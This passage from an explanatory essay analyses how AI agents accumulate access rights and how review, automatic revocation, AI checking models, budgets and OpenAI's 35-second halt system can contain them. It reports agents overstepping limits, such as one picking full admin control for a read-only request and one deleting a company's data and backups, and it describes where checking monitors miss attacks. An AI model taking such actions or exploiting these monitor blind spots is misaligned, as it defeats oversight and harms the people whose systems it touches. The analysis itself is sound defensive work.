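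This also complicates the measurements. CreepScope's exposure count assumes that each step has one correct set of needed rights, and the tasks by Yang and colleagues clearly separate ordinary tools from powerful ones. The resulting answer keys are correct for the invented tools in the tests, but with a real vendor's rights, whoever writes the key has to break ties. A system that broke a tie the other way would be marked wrong twice, for granting an unneeded right and for withholding a needed one. Some of the errors reported in studies of real services may therefore be disagreements about which risk is worse.

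*Authorization Architectures* says the field has no agreed criteria for such evaluations. It recommends measuring the share of attacks prevented, wrongful denials, delays and the burden on users. It also lists several places where an agent can have too much authority, including the tools it sees, the details of each call, the amount of data returned and the rights it passes to other agents. A system could withdraw a tool promptly after each step and still let the agent download an entire database during the step.

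### Rights for tasks instead of lasting identities

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, recommends tying access rights to tasks rather than to lasting agent identities. This is less ambitious than withdrawing rights after each step, but it still prevents most access from accumulating.

In CreepScope's 12 workflows, an agent that kept its rights had an average of 5.5 left when the task ended. If it did 100 tasks like these, each requiring different rights, and kept all those rights, it would end up with 550. If its rights ended with each task, it would start the next one with none. During a task, a malicious instruction could still make the agent use rights it no longer needed, but for minutes or hours instead of years. Withdrawing rights after each step would add protection during the task, but would do little more to prevent long-term growth than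 ending them with the task.

Noyan describes a design in which a company would start a new agent for each task, give it only the credentials the task requires, and shut it down when the task is finished or time runs out. No agent would exist between tasks, so none could hold standing access. Anything an agent had created elsewhere would remain, as would the results of actions it took on an outdated approval.

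Limiting an agent's rights to a task works only if the task ends. A bug fix has a clear end, but many people want agents to do ongoing work, such as watching a mailbox, keeping a website running or managing a calendar. The agent needs its rights for as long as that work lasts, so in practice it has standing access. As before, the owner could pair a permanent agent with temporary ones, but here the permanent agent would have very few rights and a new temporary agent would handle each message. Otherwise, the agent's rights need an end date, and somebody has to decide each time whether to renew them.

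## Can human reviewers keep pace with AI agents?

People can't check every access right that a large company's agents might acquire in a day. They can still decide the most important cases individually if software automatically ends most other rights.

### How many reviewers it would take

Participants in Baumer and colleagues' experiment made 160 decisions in 22 minutes on average, or about one every 8 seconds. At that pace, a reviewer would make about 3,500 decisions in an eight-hour day, so a company whose agents received 100,000 new rights a day would need 29 full-time reviewers to look at each right once.

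One look isn't enough, though. An agent usually needs a right on the day it receives it, so a reviewer who looks then will correctly keep it, and somebody has to look again later. Reviewers also miss things. Suppose they can make C decisions a day between them and catch a share p of the excess rights they look at. Even if every right on their lists is excess, they remove at most

C × p

excess rights a day. If more than that become excess each day, the total grows without limit, because reviewers who are already working flat out can't remove more when there is more to remove.

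Suppose that each of the 100,000 rights was for a single task and remains after the task ends, so all of them become excess. At the 76% catch rate from the experiment, the 29 reviewers would remove at most 77,000 rights a day, and the total would grow by at least 23,000 a day. The table shows the smallest number of reviewers who could stop the growth.

| Time per decision | Decisions per reviewer per day | Reviewers at a 100% catch rate | At 76% | At 5% |
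|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 3,491 | 29 | 38 | 573 |
| 1 minute | 480 | 209 | 275 | 4,167 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 1,042 | 1,371 | 20,834 |

The first row is unrealistic, because real reviewers don't get all the facts on one page or stop after 160 decisions. In eight seconds, they can't find out what an unfamiliar right allows or ask a colleague whether a project has ended. Even a minute is short if they have to read a log to see what an agent was doing.

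### How many rights agents acquire

There don't seem to be good public figures for how many rights agents acquire in a day, only counts of related things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public code, created between November 2024 and February 2026. That is about 11,000 a month, and a growing share of the tools can take actions as well as look things up. But the number of tools doesn't measure the number of rights agents acquire, because thousands of agents may use the same tool and many tools may have no users.

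The two vendor counts mentioned earlier don't show how many agents a typical company has, either. Microsoft's 209 million cloud identities include people as well as software, and GitGuardian's 28.65 million new secrets in 2025 include only leaked credentials.

But a daily total of 100,000 grants is plausible. In the 12 workflows that Yu and colleagues invented, a task needed 5.5 rights on average. If 2,000 employees each gave agents nine such tasks a day, the 18,000 tasks would need 99,000 grants. An employee with several agents working at once could easily start nine tasks in a morning.

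### What a 97% approval rate means

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of these prompts. It also describes how people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the approval rate at 97%.

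A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 3% were dangerous, and 99.9% if only one in 1,000 were. In the second case, users who approve 97% are refusing safe prompts. Telling careful users from careless ones requires knowing which prompts they should have refused.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

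The testers had less at stake than most users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most prompts with an automatic check. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout the session. The fall suggests that the number of prompts is part of the problem.

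Users do refuse other requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans arrive less often than prompts and give users more to think about, but this comparison doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans, since they may reject one simply because they want the work done differently.

Frequent prompts also lead users to give agents standing access. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules allow any command. Many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic. Changes in who uses the product may explain part of that growth, but this is still one of the few direct measurements of agents'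 standing access increasing over time.

A prompt before every action can therefore end in a permanent right to do almost anything, even though it looks like the strictest possible control. Claude Code sets the broadest permission rules aside while the automatic check is on, but it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Letting rules remove unused rights

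A person can write one rule that covers thousands of permissions and let software apply it. Netflix has done this for its applications' permissions in Amazon's cloud. In a 2018 talk, Netflix security engineer Travis McPeak argued that manual review becomes impractical as applications grow more complex and change faster. Developers want to ship features, so they ask for broad permissions, and a central team that checks every policy slows them down.

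Netflix instead gives each new application a basic set of permissions and tracks which ones it uses. A program called Repokid then removes the unused permissions and restores them if something fails. The security newsletter tl;dr sec points out that an application nobody uses therefore gradually loses all its permissions, even if the team that built it no longer exists.

According to its project page, Netflix's *Repokid* removes a role's access to a cloud service only if the role doesn't use that service at all. An application that only reads files from a storage service could therefore keep an unneeded right to delete them. Repokid also leaves in place any permissions that the role receives from a shared policy rather than its own.

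Android phones apply a similar rule on a far larger scale. If the owner hasn't opened an app for at least three months, the phone can withdraw the app's permissions, such as access to the camera, contacts and location. Google introduced this in Android 11 and extended it to what it called "billions more devices" with older versions, 9to5Google reported. One reviewer working at the participants' pace of 8 seconds per decision would need more than 1,100 working years to make a billion decisions.

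Mistakes are easy to fix on a phone, because an app can ask for the permission again when the phone's owner next opens it. Owners can also exempt particular apps, as the Android Developers Blog (2021) explains. But the rule depends on whether somebody opens the app, not on whether the app uses each permission, so a game that somebody plays every day can keep access to their contacts for years without needing it.

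Amazon's cloud customers can get a list of unused permissions from IAM Access Analyzer, but people have to remove them. *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies*, a research paper from Amazon, notes that this takes time and expertise, and that users may not know exactly what their application needs. It proposes tightening the policies automatically. Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* says that removing a permission by hand means finding an owner who can confirm it is safe to remove and coordinating three teams, with no quick way to restore it if something breaks. It says that with thousands of findings, most of this work never gets done. Sonrai sells an automatic alternative, but its account matches what access specialists told researchers about ordinary reviews.

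Quick restoration matters because wrongful removals create work for people too. Suppose a rule removes 100,000 rights a day and 2% of the removals are mistakes. If each mistake leads to a complaint that takes five minutes to settle, the company needs 21 people to handle complaints. If software detects the failure and restores the right, as at Netflix, the company needs hardly any. An attacker might then try to regain a right by causing a failure, so the software should restore only rights the application had before, and log each restoration.

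Rules that revoke unused access work less well for agents than for phone apps, because agents often use powerful tools they don't need. The rules work best on abandoned access, which human reviewers find hardest to judge because nobody is left to ask about it.

### AI systems as reviewers

Software can also assess each case. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks any action that could do real damage before the agent carries it out. The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence its decision. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then analyses the flagged actions at greater length.

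When Anthropic gave this system the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the commands, and its accuracy didn't fall as sessions got longer. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Without the second, slower check, it would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, but it would have missed only 6.6% of the real actions in which an agent had gone too far, instead of the 17% mentioned earlier.

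Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day that need checking, and ten of them are dangerous. A system that catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would let about one dangerous action through and block about 409 actions, 400 of them harmless. A person could review all 409 in a day at about a minute each. But 98% would be harmless, so the reviewer might soon release them as automatically as the testers approved prompts.

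Claude Code avoids most of this work by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. It asks the user only when the agent needs a decision or can't make progress, for example after three blocks in a row. If a block was wrong, the agent then has to retry once. This approach works less well for revoking a right that a department needs once a year, because nobody may notice the mistake until the department needs that right again.

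An AI reviewer can also block excess access before it is granted. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The reviewer detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Its default rules also cover agents that install login keys, schedule recurring jobs or change their own permissions, actions whose effects could outlast a session.

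#### Mistakes that reviewers share

A second reviewer helps much only if they catch what the first one misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI system blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught 15% of the commands the system blocked (137) but only 5% of those it missed (6), so the missed commands were apparently harder for people too. If a person like these testers had also checked every command, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

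An AI reviewer may share even more blind spots with the agent it is checking, especially if the same company trained both. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, if a user asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change and the agent overwrites the project's shared history, the checking model might treat the request as permission. The agent presumably misread the request in the same way. Using a checking model from another developer might help, but that would need testing.

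Attackers can look for these mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and found some that the checking model missed. Anthropic then improved the model, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

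Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the sessions.

All these tests concern single actions, whereas an access reviewer has to judge whether somebody will still need a right next month. The AI models in Noyan's tests came closer to that by choosing rights for each task, but even at the most permissive setting, they denied a needed right in 10% of tasks. With 18,000 tasks a day, agents would have to ask for more access or give up in 1,800 of them. An AI reviewer could decide those requests too, but its mistakes might compound those of the first model.

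### Quotas and caps

A company can also limit how much access its agents acquire. Reviewers can remove at most C × p excess rights a day, so a daily quota on new rights at or below that number would make it possible for them to keep up. A reviewer who takes a minute per decision and catches half of the excess rights could support a quota of 240 new rights a day. At 5.5 rights per task, that allows only about 44 tasks a day, so a quota on every right would cancel most of the benefit of having agents. A quota on only the rights that outlast a task would be much less restrictive.

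A cap limits the total access an agent may hold at one time. An agent at the cap has to give up a right to get another. This moves part of the reviewer's job to the agent, which has better information about what it has finished using. However, a cap that simply counts rights would encourage agents to request broad ones. An agent with room for one more right would do better to ask for control of a whole database than for permission to read one table.

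Weighting rights reduces that problem. Parkinson and colleagues suggest counting a right to read as 1, a right to write as 3 and a right to administer as 9. In their design, an agent uses up a budget while it holds extra rights, and the budget refills gradually. The agent uses it up faster if the rights it already holds are more powerful or if it has asked more often.

The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is reading untrusted material, reading sensitive data, and being able to send information out or change things. The design multiplies the price by

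1 / (1 − f)

where f is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the agent already has. With one of the three abilities, the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third outright. An ability still counts after the agent has returned the right behind it, because the agent may remember what it read. If an agent has read a customer file and then a stranger's web page, it can't send an email until somebody starts a new session without the old memory.

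Budgets for access were proposed as early as 2004, when a report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on access to secret documents. One token would cover the risk of letting an average person with clearance read one document on screen for a day. Later researchers worried that people would spend whatever they had left before the budget expired, and found it hard to decide how much of the budget each task should use. An agent can compare how much each option would use before every action without getting tired, and a budget that refills continuously gives it no deadline to spend by. But people save their budget partly because they fear an audit, and an agent doesn't, so the system has to enforce the limit rather than rely on the agent to economise. Parkinson and colleagues offer their design as a proposal and leave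 open how well it would work.

Limiting each agent's rights doesn't limit the total across all agents. If 1,000 agents may each hold 20 rights, together they may hold 20,000, and starting another 1,000 agents doubles that. Parkinson and colleagues partly address this by making helper agents inherit the abilities already counted against the agent that started them, but their system can't track information passed between unrelated agents. *Authorization Architectures* names limits on combined authority as one of two main unsolved problems in the field.

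People also have to resist raising the cap. An agent that reaches it stops working, and its owner will complain. If the company raises the cap after every complaint and never lowers it, the cap will keep rising, just as access accumulates. A temporary increase that expires automatically would avoid this.

### Stopping an agent in 35 seconds

Stopping an agent can be much faster than reclaiming its access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the AI models running in the company's research and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. The system supplements the isolated environments that, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), contain models during research.

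*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the halt works. A monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue and refuses the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking at every request. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service returns.

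A person doesn't always have to decide whether to stop a job. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's system stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Thirty-five seconds is fast compared with any access review, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's data and backups took only nine. The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, whether a person or an automated system makes it, so they don't include the time it takes to notice the problem.

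Halting an agent doesn't by itself revoke its access. If a company halted the agent that set up the nightly sales report, the account and key it had created would still work. Background scripts like Ash's would also keep running, because they don't need any output from the model. If the company later restarted the agent with the same credentials, the agent would have the same access as before.

Halting an agent gives people time to review its access. While it is running, anyone revoking its rights has to act faster than the agent can use them or create new ones. Once it has stopped and somebody has disabled the accounts and scripts it left behind, reviewers can spend a day working out which of those the company needs. This is far easier if the agent's actions are in one log.

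### Decisions that people can still make one at a time

If most access rights end automatically with the task, reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Suppose one in 100 of the company's 18,000 daily tasks needs lasting access, such as an account for a nightly report. That makes 180 requests a day, and one full-time reviewer could spend 2 minutes 40 seconds on each. Two reviewers could spend over five minutes on each, enough to ask the person who wants the report a question.

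Each lasting right should also have an end date, so renewals add to the work. If reviewers renew a share r of rights each time they expire, the number of decisions a day eventually settles at

180 / (1 − r)

Renewing half of the rights would lead to 360 decisions a day, enough work for two reviewers at the original pace, while renewing 95% would lead to 3,600, enough for 20. Reviewers who renew nearly everything therefore create most of their own future workload, although it would take years to build up fully if rights last 90 days. Some of those renewals would be justified, and the company could let well-established rights last longer.

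A person should decide whether an agent gets the power to create accounts, grant rights to others or delete backups, because mistakes with these powers can multiply or be impossible to undo. A person should also decide on any right that would be dangerous in combination with those the agent already has. An agent should rarely need such rights, and the person who approves them should know what the task is for. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode. Anthropic's own experiment suggests that these reviews help only if they don't follow a long series of routine prompts.

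People can also review the rules for access. Deciding that every account an agent creates will expire after seven days takes longer than judging one account, but it settles thousands of cases. Because a bad rule causes thousands of mistakes, it makes sense to try a new one first on a small share of access rights and count how many have to be restored.

A company can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally sending them a fake request that they ought to refuse, as Anthropic did. It should make sure that approving the fake has no effect. If reviewers approve most of the fakes, the company should send them fewer requests or explain each request better before relying on their approval.
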